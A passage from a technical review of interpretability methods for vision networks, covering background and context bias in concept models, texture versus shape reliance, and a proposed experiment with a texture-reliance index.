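Machinery was by far the hardest background. This category contains only photographs of engine rooms, so the result may not extend to other machines. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the rich texture of engine rooms could explain the result, but they did not test this. Texture alone is an unlikely explanation, because forests are also richly textured and most scores rose on forest backgrounds, including a gain of 16% for chairs.

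The researchers think that concept models sometimes treat the background as evidence for the object. They expected animals to be harder to tell apart from vegetation, yet the scores for many animals rose on fields. But the scores for boats rose more on open land (badlands and buttes) than at the water. Few training photographs can have shown boats in such places, so a simpler explanation is that plain backgrounds contain little that a model could mistake for the object.

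Some of the drops are also partly due to the labels. Potted plants lost 16.5% in front of gardens, where a model loses points for correctly marking a plant in the background.

The study's abstract warns of poor performance on roads, and its conclusion gives wild animals as the example. That would matter for a car that has to brake for a deer, but the tables show only small effects for most large animals:

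| On roads | Net2Vec | Averaged local vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Wild boar | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| African elephant | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Horse | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Cow | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Sheep | +1.2 | −2.2 |

The fox and the boar each had only ten test photographs, and the tables give no margins of error, so differences of 1 or 2% could easily be noise. Net2Vec reports larger losses on roads for other things, such as boats (10.9%), street signs (9.7%) and ladybirds (9.5%). If the models relied on typical surroundings, we would expect the opposite result for street signs.

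### Two ways to lose a third of the score

These scores don't reveal where the errors were. Suppose a bicycle covers 20 positions and the model marks exactly those, for an IoU of 1. In front of an engine room, the IoU could fall to about 0.65 in two ways:

- The model still marks the whole bicycle but also marks 11 positions on pipes and valves, so the IoU is 20/31.
- The model marks no machinery but misses 7 positions on the bicycle, so the IoU is 13/20.

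In the first case, the model has confused one local pattern with another, as we would expect from a model that relies on texture. In the second case, the vectors on the bicycle have changed although the bicycle has not, so they must also carry information about its surroundings.

Receptive fields in late layers are large enough to make the second case possible. In VGG16's 13th convolution, the late layer in this study, a leg of 20 × 60 pixels fills only about 3% of one position's receptive field. The vector at a position on the leg can therefore depend on the ground and the rest of the body, so a concept model that takes only that vector as input may use context as well as texture.

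Late layers nevertheless gave the best masks. The table shows the average IoU over all concepts and networks.

| Concept model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Averaged local vectors | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The standard deviations are around 0.25, because some concepts and networks are much easier than others. We cannot tell how much of the improvement from early to late layers comes from better features of the object and how much from a wider view of the scene.

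### Bias in the training images and bias in the network

A concept model can pick up a background bias from its own training images. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, grass helps predict "cow". Alternatively, the network itself may represent cows differently, or less clearly, when there is no grass.

To separate these causes, Schwalbe and colleagues trained new concept models on objects with randomised backgrounds. Grass then no longer predicts "cow", so using it does little to help a concept model. They attribute any improvement to bias in the original training images, which new images can remove. If the score still drops on some background, the network may be responsible.

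The retrained models did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on ordinary photographs. Cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people improved most consistently, which suggests that their training images had been part of the problem. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per training image worked no better than using one. The mosaics had no clear advantage over plain photographs. The concept vectors also changed considerably, so the choice of background affects which direction researchers take to represent "cow".

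The evidence that the remaining drops come from the network is weaker. An engine room may contain rods and wheels that resemble parts of a bicycle, and a linear model might be unable to separate the two however varied its training images are. Even so, the network could represent bicycles well and independently of the background.

The improvement from the new training images was clearest in early layers. In VGG16, the early layer was the fourth convolution, where the receptive field is only 14 pixels wide. In ViT, it was the step that turns each patch into a vector, before any information passes between patches. Many positions on an object in these layers contain no information about the background, so at least part of the improvement must have come from learning to reject more kinds of background rather than from ignoring context at the object's own positions.

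### A frisbee and a dog

To find out whether a network uses context, researchers can trace its decisions backwards. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, did this for two segmentation networks and two object detectors. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for one detected object and divides it among the units that produced it. If unit *j* has relevance $R_j$ and unit *i* contributed $z_{ij}$ to its input, then *i* receives

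$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{m} z_{mj}}\, R_j.$$

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 4 received an input of 6 from one channel and 2 from another, the first channel gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets 1. Repeating this layer by layer produces a heatmap over the pixels. Dreyer and colleagues followed the relevance passing through a single channel to see which part of the heatmap that channel contributed.

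They then calculated a context score for each channel, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or mask. A channel with a score of 0.8 for "frisbee" relies mostly on the frisbee's surroundings. To check these scores, they replaced the backgrounds with noise or flat colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the context scores. Scores based on where a channel was active had almost the same correlation, 0.65, but greatly overestimated the use of context.

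In one case, the detector YOLOv6 relied on channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted a dog out of a photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Painting out a dog can leave traces that disturb the network, so they also switched off the dog channels without editing the photograph. This lowered the frisbee's raw score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was none. The drop is modest, but it shows that the dog contributed to the decision.

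The effect was stronger for surfboards. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contain a person, while only 5% of images with a person contain a surfboard. Switching off person channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detections. In some photographs, the detector missed the surfboard after Dreyer and colleagues switched off just three of the layer's 512 channels.

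The same channel can respond to an object in one image and to an object's surroundings in another. One channel responded to a wavy texture found in blankets, birds' feathers and the water around boats. A concept model for "boat" that gave this channel a large weight would rely on both texture and context.

### Newer networks still use context

Larger training sets and newer designs have not removed this dependence. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects that usually appear together, such as a dog and a frisbee, with photographs of unusual combinations. All the networks they report scored lower on the unusual combinations, by 5.4 percentage points for a large object detector and 11.0 for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP was trained on far more data than the original CLIP, whose gap was 9.5 points.

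Photographs of unusual combinations might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also generated scenes and asked people to list the objects in them. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with things that never accompany it in MS COCO. For a classifier based on DINOv3, the figures were 98.0% and 67.0%. The object was therefore clear enough to recognise, and the classifier had come to depend too much on the things that usually appear with it. A version trained on images with extra pasted objects reached 96%.

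In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) found that new backgrounds mainly cause object detectors to miss objects, the second of the two errors in the bicycle example. They replaced the backgrounds in photographs of single objects and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%, partly because the researchers chose backgrounds that contained nothing the detectors should find. The objects' pixels were almost unchanged, so the extra misses must come from the new surroundings or from the way the objects were blended into them.

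Zlotnikov and colleagues found that changing the background reduced detection least when the new background was moderately typical for the object. They ranked backgrounds by how often the object occurs in such scenes, then counted how often a detector proposed any box that roughly fitted the object. Compared with the original photographs, this rate fell by 22.5% in the least typical fifth of the backgrounds, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most typical fifth. Scores on unaltered photographs were also highest in the middle. This pattern is consistent with the result for boats in the desert, and it means that a low score on an unfamiliar background can have causes other than a missing cue.

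### When context is legitimate evidence

Context helps a network recognise objects in photographs. A white blur between a person and a leaping dog is probably a frisbee. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), recognition fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when objects appeared on plain or noisy backgrounds instead of natural ones. When shown backgrounds without any object, the networks still guessed related classes. A network that ignored all context would be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

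A concept model is meant to show whether a layer represents a concept. A good score that comes from pavement is therefore not evidence that the layer represents legs, even if pavement predicts legs very well. Schwalbe and colleagues apply this standard when they write that a fox should remain a fox on a road or in a field.

The line between a concept and its background is less clear for parts of objects. A pair of jeans on a washing line can have the outline and texture of two legs, but the missing body distinguishes it from legs. The torso lies outside the mask of a leg, yet being attached to a body is part of what makes something a leg. Pavement is background because people walk on many surfaces.

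One way to decide whether information is background is to ask whether a person would still use the same word after the surroundings changed. Legs on grass are still legs, so a model should be able to recognize them without pavement. A leg is also still a leg when a car door hides the rest of the person, so a model may use the torso as evidence but should not require it. For a pedestrian detector, recognizing legs without a visible torso is as important as recognizing them without pavement, because people step out from behind parked cars.

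### What a larger window can learn from the surroundings

A window makes it easier for a concept model to use context because each position in it has its own weights. Suppose a layer has one channel for glossy paint and another for asphalt. A concept model for "car" adds the paint value at the middle of the window to the asphalt value at the position below it, and predicts a car if the sum exceeds 1.5.

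| Scene | Paint in the middle | Asphalt below | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Empty road | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Painted door | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Car on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The model gets the first three scenes right and misses the car on grass. If it could read only the middle position, it would have to rely on paint, so it would find both cars but also mark the door as a car.

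If the training photographs contain no cars on grass, the window model has a perfect score and the one-position model does not. The window model also relies less on texture, because glossy paint alone is no longer enough to identify a car. A test that measured only reliance on texture would therefore show an improvement, even though the model has learned only that cars stand on asphalt and nothing about their shape.

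In this example, a one-position model trained on masks could not use asphalt in the same way. Asphalt is active only on the road, where the correct answer is "no", so training would give it a negative weight or none. In a late layer, however, the vector on the car may contain some information about the road, and the one-position model could then make the same mistake as the window model.

The closest real comparison comes from the image-level and mask-trained models of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. The table compares their accuracy on ordinary photographs and on random backgrounds that did not contain the object. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

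| Labels | Weights | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | one per channel and position | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Image-level | one per channel | 0.848 | 0.571 |
| Masks | one per channel and position | 0.633 | 0.590 |
| Masks | one per channel | 0.728 | 0.607 |

The type of label had a much larger effect than the number of weights. Models trained on image-level labels lost most of their advantage over guessing, whereas models trained on masks started lower but lost less. This fits the earlier argument that masks, unlike image-level labels, discourage a model from using the road to find a car.

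The extra weights did not help on random backgrounds with either kind of label. Some models for "building" that had separate weights for each position responded strongly to an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Models with one weight per channel did this much less.

A detection concept model falls in between. Its labels give the location of the concept, so a distant patch of sky is of little use. But the model makes only one prediction per window, and the labels don't separate the car from the asphalt directly beneath it. A tighter window would include less of the surroundings, though the receptive fields at its edges would still extend beyond the concept.

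Testing for this would take little computation, since Schwalbe and colleagues found that one new background per image and a single late layer gave useful results. Researchers could train models with different window sizes and compare how much their scores fall on new backgrounds. They would need to be careful with composite training images, because a window can cover both sides of the seam around a pasted object. A model could then learn to detect the seam, which would look like learning the object's outline.

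## How to measure a concept model's reliance on texture

To find out whether a leg model relies on the texture of denim or the outline of a leg, researchers have to change one cue, keep the other the same and check whether the model still finds the leg. A mask score cannot show which cue the model uses.

### Four ways to alter a picture

| Change to the picture | If the model follows texture | If the model follows shape |
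|---|---|---|
| Fill the outline of the leg with a different texture | it misses the leg | it still finds the leg |
| Cut the leg into pieces and scatter them | it marks the pieces | it finds nothing |
| Show only a silhouette or edges | it misses the leg | it still finds the leg |
| Paste a patch of denim onto a wall | it marks the patch | it ignores the patch |

Real models will mostly fall somewhere in between, and each change can mislead.

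Filling the outline with a new texture produces a picture unlike the network's training images, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to texture. To help correct for this, the researcher also makes a sham edit, using the same software to replace the denim with denim from another photograph. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 after the sham edit and to 0.30 after the real one, the researcher attributes only the 0.30 difference between the two edited scores to texture.

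A new texture can also make the outline easier to find. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test that filled the object with one random texture and the background with another. A simple rule that separated the textures and guessed which region was the object, for example from its size or position, did quite well. The researchers therefore added pictures in which a straight line divided the object into two textures.

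The result of a scrambling test depends on how the image is cut. Heinert and colleagues compared several ways of shuffling images and checked whether the resulting shape-bias scores ranked networks in the same order as the cue-conflict test. The rank correlation was 0.91 with irregular cells, 0.27 with a square grid and −0.30 with a grid of diamonds, which partly reversed the order. Scrambling tests of concept masks require cutting and moving the true mask along with the image, as they did for segmentation networks.

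Silhouettes are the least natural of these pictures. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made silhouettes of the objects in photographs that their networks had classified correctly. ResNet-50 recognised only 4% of the silhouettes and GoogLeNet 10%. If a leg model succeeds on silhouettes, that is good evidence that it can use shape, but if it fails, the cause may be that the network produced unusual activations.

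The sharp edges of a pasted denim patch could trigger a concept model whatever the patch contains, so the fair comparison is a patch of wool or brick with the same outline. The outline should be an irregular blob, because a long strip of denim looks like a leg. Pasting patches is the only one of the four tests that directly measures false positives.

It also helps to ask people what they see in the altered pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues had 88 people name the shapes and textures in two datasets. Agreement about the textures was 0.29 for the cue-conflict images and 0.80 for the newer REFINED-BIAS images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If people can't recognise a texture, a model's failure to respond to it is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on texture.

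### Predicting the effect of a texture

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) built a dataset in which they knew how much a texture affected each prediction. They took Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and replaced the surface of each item with a texture. In the training images, all T-shirts had spirals and all other shirts had zigzags, while the remaining classes had dots and stripes. A network could therefore use texture to tell the two kinds of shirt apart.

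For the test, they blended the textures, for example by making a spiral T-shirt 10% more zigzag, and recorded how much the network's T-shirt score changed. This gave them a true sensitivity for each image. They then tried to predict it with whole-image concept vectors for the textures. Their method, RCAV, takes a step of length α along the concept vector **v** and measures the change in the class score *h*:

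$$s = h\Big(\mathbf{a} + \alpha \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}\Big) - h(\mathbf{a}).$$

TCAV uses only the slope at the starting point. RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 64% of the time and TCAV 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. For identifying the most sensitive quarter of the images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.77 for RCAV and 0.51 for TCAV.

On the clothes, RCAV showed an effect in only two neighbouring layers. Pfau and colleagues explain this by showing that the change from one texture to another did not move the activations in a consistent direction, so a single vector can't represent it well. On slides of lymph nodes, where the concept was image contrast, RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly.

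Another test used concepts that should not matter, such as texture for great white sharks. TCAV found a significant effect in every layer tested. RCAV found none after correcting for the number of tests, mainly because it compared each concept vector with vectors trained on shuffled labels. GoogLeNet may not ignore texture in sharks entirely, but a method that finds an effect everywhere is of little use for identifying which concepts matter.

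This benchmark shows whether a vector for "zigzag" predicts how zigzags affect a network. It has no masks, and it doesn't set texture against shape or test whether a vector for an object, such as "shirt", has picked up the object's texture.

Two other studies come closer to comparing cues but leave the same gap. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) compared how well vectors for "fur" and "tail" retrieved pictures of cats. "Tail" did better in the late layers of three networks, and the paper suggests that these layers are more sensitive to shape. But a cat's tail is covered in fur, so the vector for "tail" could also have depended on texture. *TextCAM* (2025) used computer-generated red and blue cubes and balls, so that shape and colour varied separately. It named the correct shape and the correct colour in all 100 test images for each, even with yellow cylinders added as a distraction. The same design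 with denim and wool in place of red and blue would be a useful test of concept models.

### Channels named after textures

Chen and colleagues tested whether the names Network Dissection gives to channels show which cues a network uses. They switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict images the network no longer labelled correctly. One channel in AlexNet's fourth layer was named "spiralled", a texture. Without it, AlexNet changed its answer for 22 images it had classified by texture and 18 it had classified by shape. The channel helped AlexNet recognise the shapes of clocks and cars, which have circular parts.

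On average, AlexNet's texture channels mattered almost twice as much for texture as for shape. In a version of AlexNet trained on images with small changes designed to fool the network (adversarial training), the texture channels mattered about equally for both.

Adversarial training also raised the share of cue-conflict decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 25% to 67%. Yet it gave GoogLeNet 34% more channels named after textures and 26% fewer named after parts. Counting channel names is therefore a poor way to measure texture reliance. A channel that best matches "spiralled" may be detecting curves, which a network can use to build outlines.

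### A one-position model with new textures

The 2026 study of vision transformers is the closest existing test of a segmentation concept model. Its concept was "figure", the main object in a photograph as opposed to the background. The researchers trained a linear model on single patches from each layer of 25 frozen transformers, using photographs with one dominant object. They then tested these linear models on pictures that kept the original outlines but had random textures or colours.

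Accuracy did not fall for several transformers. Most networks trained to classify ImageNet objects did substantially worse on the new pictures, particularly on those with plain colours, but still beat a baseline that used only each patch's position in the image. Models trained on randomly initialised transformers did much worse even on ordinary photographs, so the information came from training rather than the architecture.

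Further tests used artificial shapes to find which properties of the outline mattered. The models strongly favoured regions surrounded on all sides by background, had a weaker preference for convex regions, and showed no clear preference for symmetrical ones.

This is good evidence that a single position in a transformer can carry information about shape, and that a linear model can use it. It is weaker evidence about legs, because denim may appear in half of the training examples for "leg". Main objects come in every texture, so relying on any particular one would have helped the model little in training. The study left out patches that contained both object and background, so it did not test how accurately the models traced the edge. It also did not compare single patches with windows.

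Similar tests would work for features from sparse autoencoders, but there seem to be no published results yet. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that some of these features are not tied to one place, so researchers should compare the whole map before and after the change, not just the area inside the outline.

### The missing experiment

Testing the review's suggestion would require varying the window and the target separately, then testing every model on altered pictures. Legs in VGG16 would be a reasonable first case. In the seventh convolution, one position has a receptive field 40 pixels wide, too small for a leg 70 pixels high, but a window 9 positions high and 3 wide covers 72 × 48 pixels, which is enough. In the thirteenth convolution, one position already covers the whole leg. If a window reduces texture reliance only in the seventh convolution,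 the wider view is probably responsible. If it also does so in the thirteenth, the arrangement of the vectors probably helps independently of the wider view.

A fair comparison also needs a similar number of weights. With 256 channels, a one-position model in the seventh convolution has 256 weights and the window model has 6,912. A third model can separate the effect of the extra weights from the effect of arrangement. It reads the same window, but with the middle vector in place and the other 26 shuffled at random for every example, in training and in testing. It has as many weights as the window model, but it can't learn how the surrounding vectors are arranged.

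Each of the three models would be trained to predict masks and, separately, to predict centres, giving six combinations. All six should use the same photographs, optimiser and number of training runs. The optimiser matters because a model with many more weights than examples can fit its training images perfectly in many ways, and different optimisers then produce different vectors, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for whole-image models.

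It would help to include two concepts whose reliance on texture we already know. A model for "striped" should depend heavily on texture, and a model for the digit 3 on a traffic sign should not. If the test failed to show this difference, we could learn little from its results for legs.

### An index of texture reliance

Masks and centres need a common score. One option is the hit rate *H*, the share of images in which the model's highest-scoring position falls on a leg. It needs no threshold and works for both targets. With *c* for the hit rate of random guessing, texture reliance is

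$$R = \frac{H_{\text{sham}} - H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{sham}} - c},$$

where "sham" means that another sample of the same texture fills the outline and "new" means that a different texture does. An *R* of 0 means that the new texture made no difference, and an *R* of 1 means that the model was reduced to guessing. The index is unreliable if the model does little better than guessing after the sham edit.

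The hit rates below are invented, with *c* = 0.05.

| Reads | Target | Hit rate, sham | Hit rate, new texture | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | mask | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One position | centre | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled window | mask | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled window | centre | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Intact window | mask | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Intact window | centre | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

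For the first row, *R* is (0.65 − 0.35)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 0.50. In this invented case, the detection model in the last row relies much less on texture than the standard segmentation model in the first. The shuffled window has the same *R* as a single position, so the extra weights and the wider view did not lower *R* by themselves. Changing only the target lowers *R* by 0.10, and so does adding only the arrangement. Making both changes lowers it by 0.30, which would mean that a window is most useful to a model that predicts centres.

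If *R* were 0.40 in both rows for the intact window, the window and the target would each help alone, but combining them would not help further. If *R* were 0.50 for every mask model and 0.40 for every centre model, the whole difference would come from the target.

The index should be reported with the hit rates, because a model that finds few legs of any kind can have a low *R*. It should also be reported with the results of two other tests. The pasted patch of denim catches false alarms, and a change of background catches a window model that has only switched from relying on denim to relying on pavement.

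Small test sets would be too noisy to reliably distinguish similar values of *R*. With 500 images, a hit rate of 0.50 has a margin of error of about ±0.04, and the hit rates for an *R* of 0.50 and an *R* of 0.40 differ by only about 0.06. With 2,000 images, the margin falls to about ±0.02. Using the same photographs for every model and every edit reduces the noise further.

### Is it the concept model or the network?

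A high *R* could mean that the concept model relied on texture even though the layer also encoded shape, or that the layer encoded little besides texture. Training the same concept model on a shape-biased network helps to distinguish these cases. Islam and colleagues did this on ResNet-50 with their read-outs, which predicted the class of each pixel. The table shows the mean IoU in percent.

| Network's training images | Ordinary photographs | Restyled photographs | Share kept |
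|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.6 | 8.5 | 14% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 53.7 | 26.4 | 49% |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 58.0 | 9.0 | 16% |

The read-outs had the same design, so the difference in *R* between the first two rows comes from the networks' features. If windows changed *R* by much less than that difference, the choice of network would affect *R* more than the choice of concept model.

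In the last row, fine-tuning on ordinary photographs removed nearly all of the benefit. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The network relied mainly on shape until they fine-tuned it on ImageNet, after which about 80% of its decisions were based on texture. The shape-trained network in this control should therefore not finish its training on ordinary photographs.

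Adversarial training also produces such a network, but it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 58%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) proposes training images modelled on how human sight develops. For segmentation networks, *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) reports that restyling half or three quarters of the segments in the training images gave most of the gain in shape bias and kept accuracy on ordinary images close to the original network's.

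A randomly initialised network has learned nothing about legs, so any success in finding them there comes from the concept model and the architecture. When Islam and colleagues replaced a one-layer read-out with a three-layer one, which also has a larger window, the score for separating objects from background rose from 70.6 to 79.8 on the trained ResNet-50 and by a similar amount, from 48.0 to 58.0, on an untrained one. The larger read-out had apparently learned to find objects partly by itself. The score for naming the class rose from 50.9 to 61.6 on the trained network but did not rise on the untrained one, so that improvement depended on what the network had learned. If a window lowers *R* for legs on an untrained network too, the concept model has probably built its own template of a leg.

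A more flexible read-out, such as a small network with one hidden layer, can show whether a linear model has missed information. If the linear window model has an *R* of 0.50 and the flexible one has an *R* of 0.20, the window contained usable information about shape that a weighted sum could not extract. This result is convincing only if the flexible read-out does badly on the untrained network.

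Another test is to retrain the same linear model on pictures with random textures inside the outlines. If it then finds legs in both ordinary and altered photographs, the layer already contained information about shape, and the first model relied on denim because denim was enough to predict its training labels. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that this will often happen. Linear classifiers on frozen layers of AlexNet identified the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, although AlexNet itself tends to classify such images by texture. On ResNet-50's last activation map, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

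In ResNet-50, the classifier's accuracy for shape fell after the network averaged each channel over all positions. This fits the idea that the arrangement of vectors carries some of the information about shape. But averaging also leaves the classifier with far fewer inputs, which could explain part of the drop.

### Masks and their cost

Segmentation models need few labelled images. Schwalbe and colleagues trained some of theirs on only 10 images per concept, because each image supplies at least 256 positions and their models typically had 500 weights or fewer. For a window of 27 positions, keeping the same ratio of examples to weights would take 270 images. More may be needed, since neighbouring windows overlap and are far from independent examples. With 2,000 test images as well, each concept would require a lot of outlining by hand.

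Promptable segmentation models such as SAM 3, which outline whatever a user points to or describes, could automate most of this work. Chen and colleagues made their silhouettes with an older segmentation network and did not select or correct them by hand. If the software outlines each leg separately, the same masks can supply both targets, because the middle of each leg's mask gives its centre.

The segmentation model may rely on texture too. If it includes the denim jacket tied around someone's waist in the mask of a leg, the concept model learns this mistake, and the test then counts it as correct. Researchers should run the segmentation model only on the original photograph and reuse that mask for every altered version, since a new texture could also cause segmentation errors. People should check the test masks, or at least a large sample of them. Errors in the training masks matter less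 if all six concept models share them, although a window model might learn a systematic error more easily.

Synthetic pictures avoid the problem. In the Elements dataset of Nicolson and colleagues, a program places every item, so it could also write out exact masks. Researchers could make 50%, 90% or 100% of the triangles striped in training and measure how quickly *R* rises for each concept model. This would be an easy first trial, though simple shapes on a plain background can't show how often denim and legs occur together in real photographs.

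Computing time should be manageable. The 2026 study of vision transformers fitted 3,108 linear models in 120 hours on a single type of graphics processor, or a little over two minutes each. Training six concept models for each of ten concepts, in three layers of three networks and with five runs each, would produce 2,700 models. Those with windows would take longer to train. Most of the effort, however, would go into making and checking the altered pictures.
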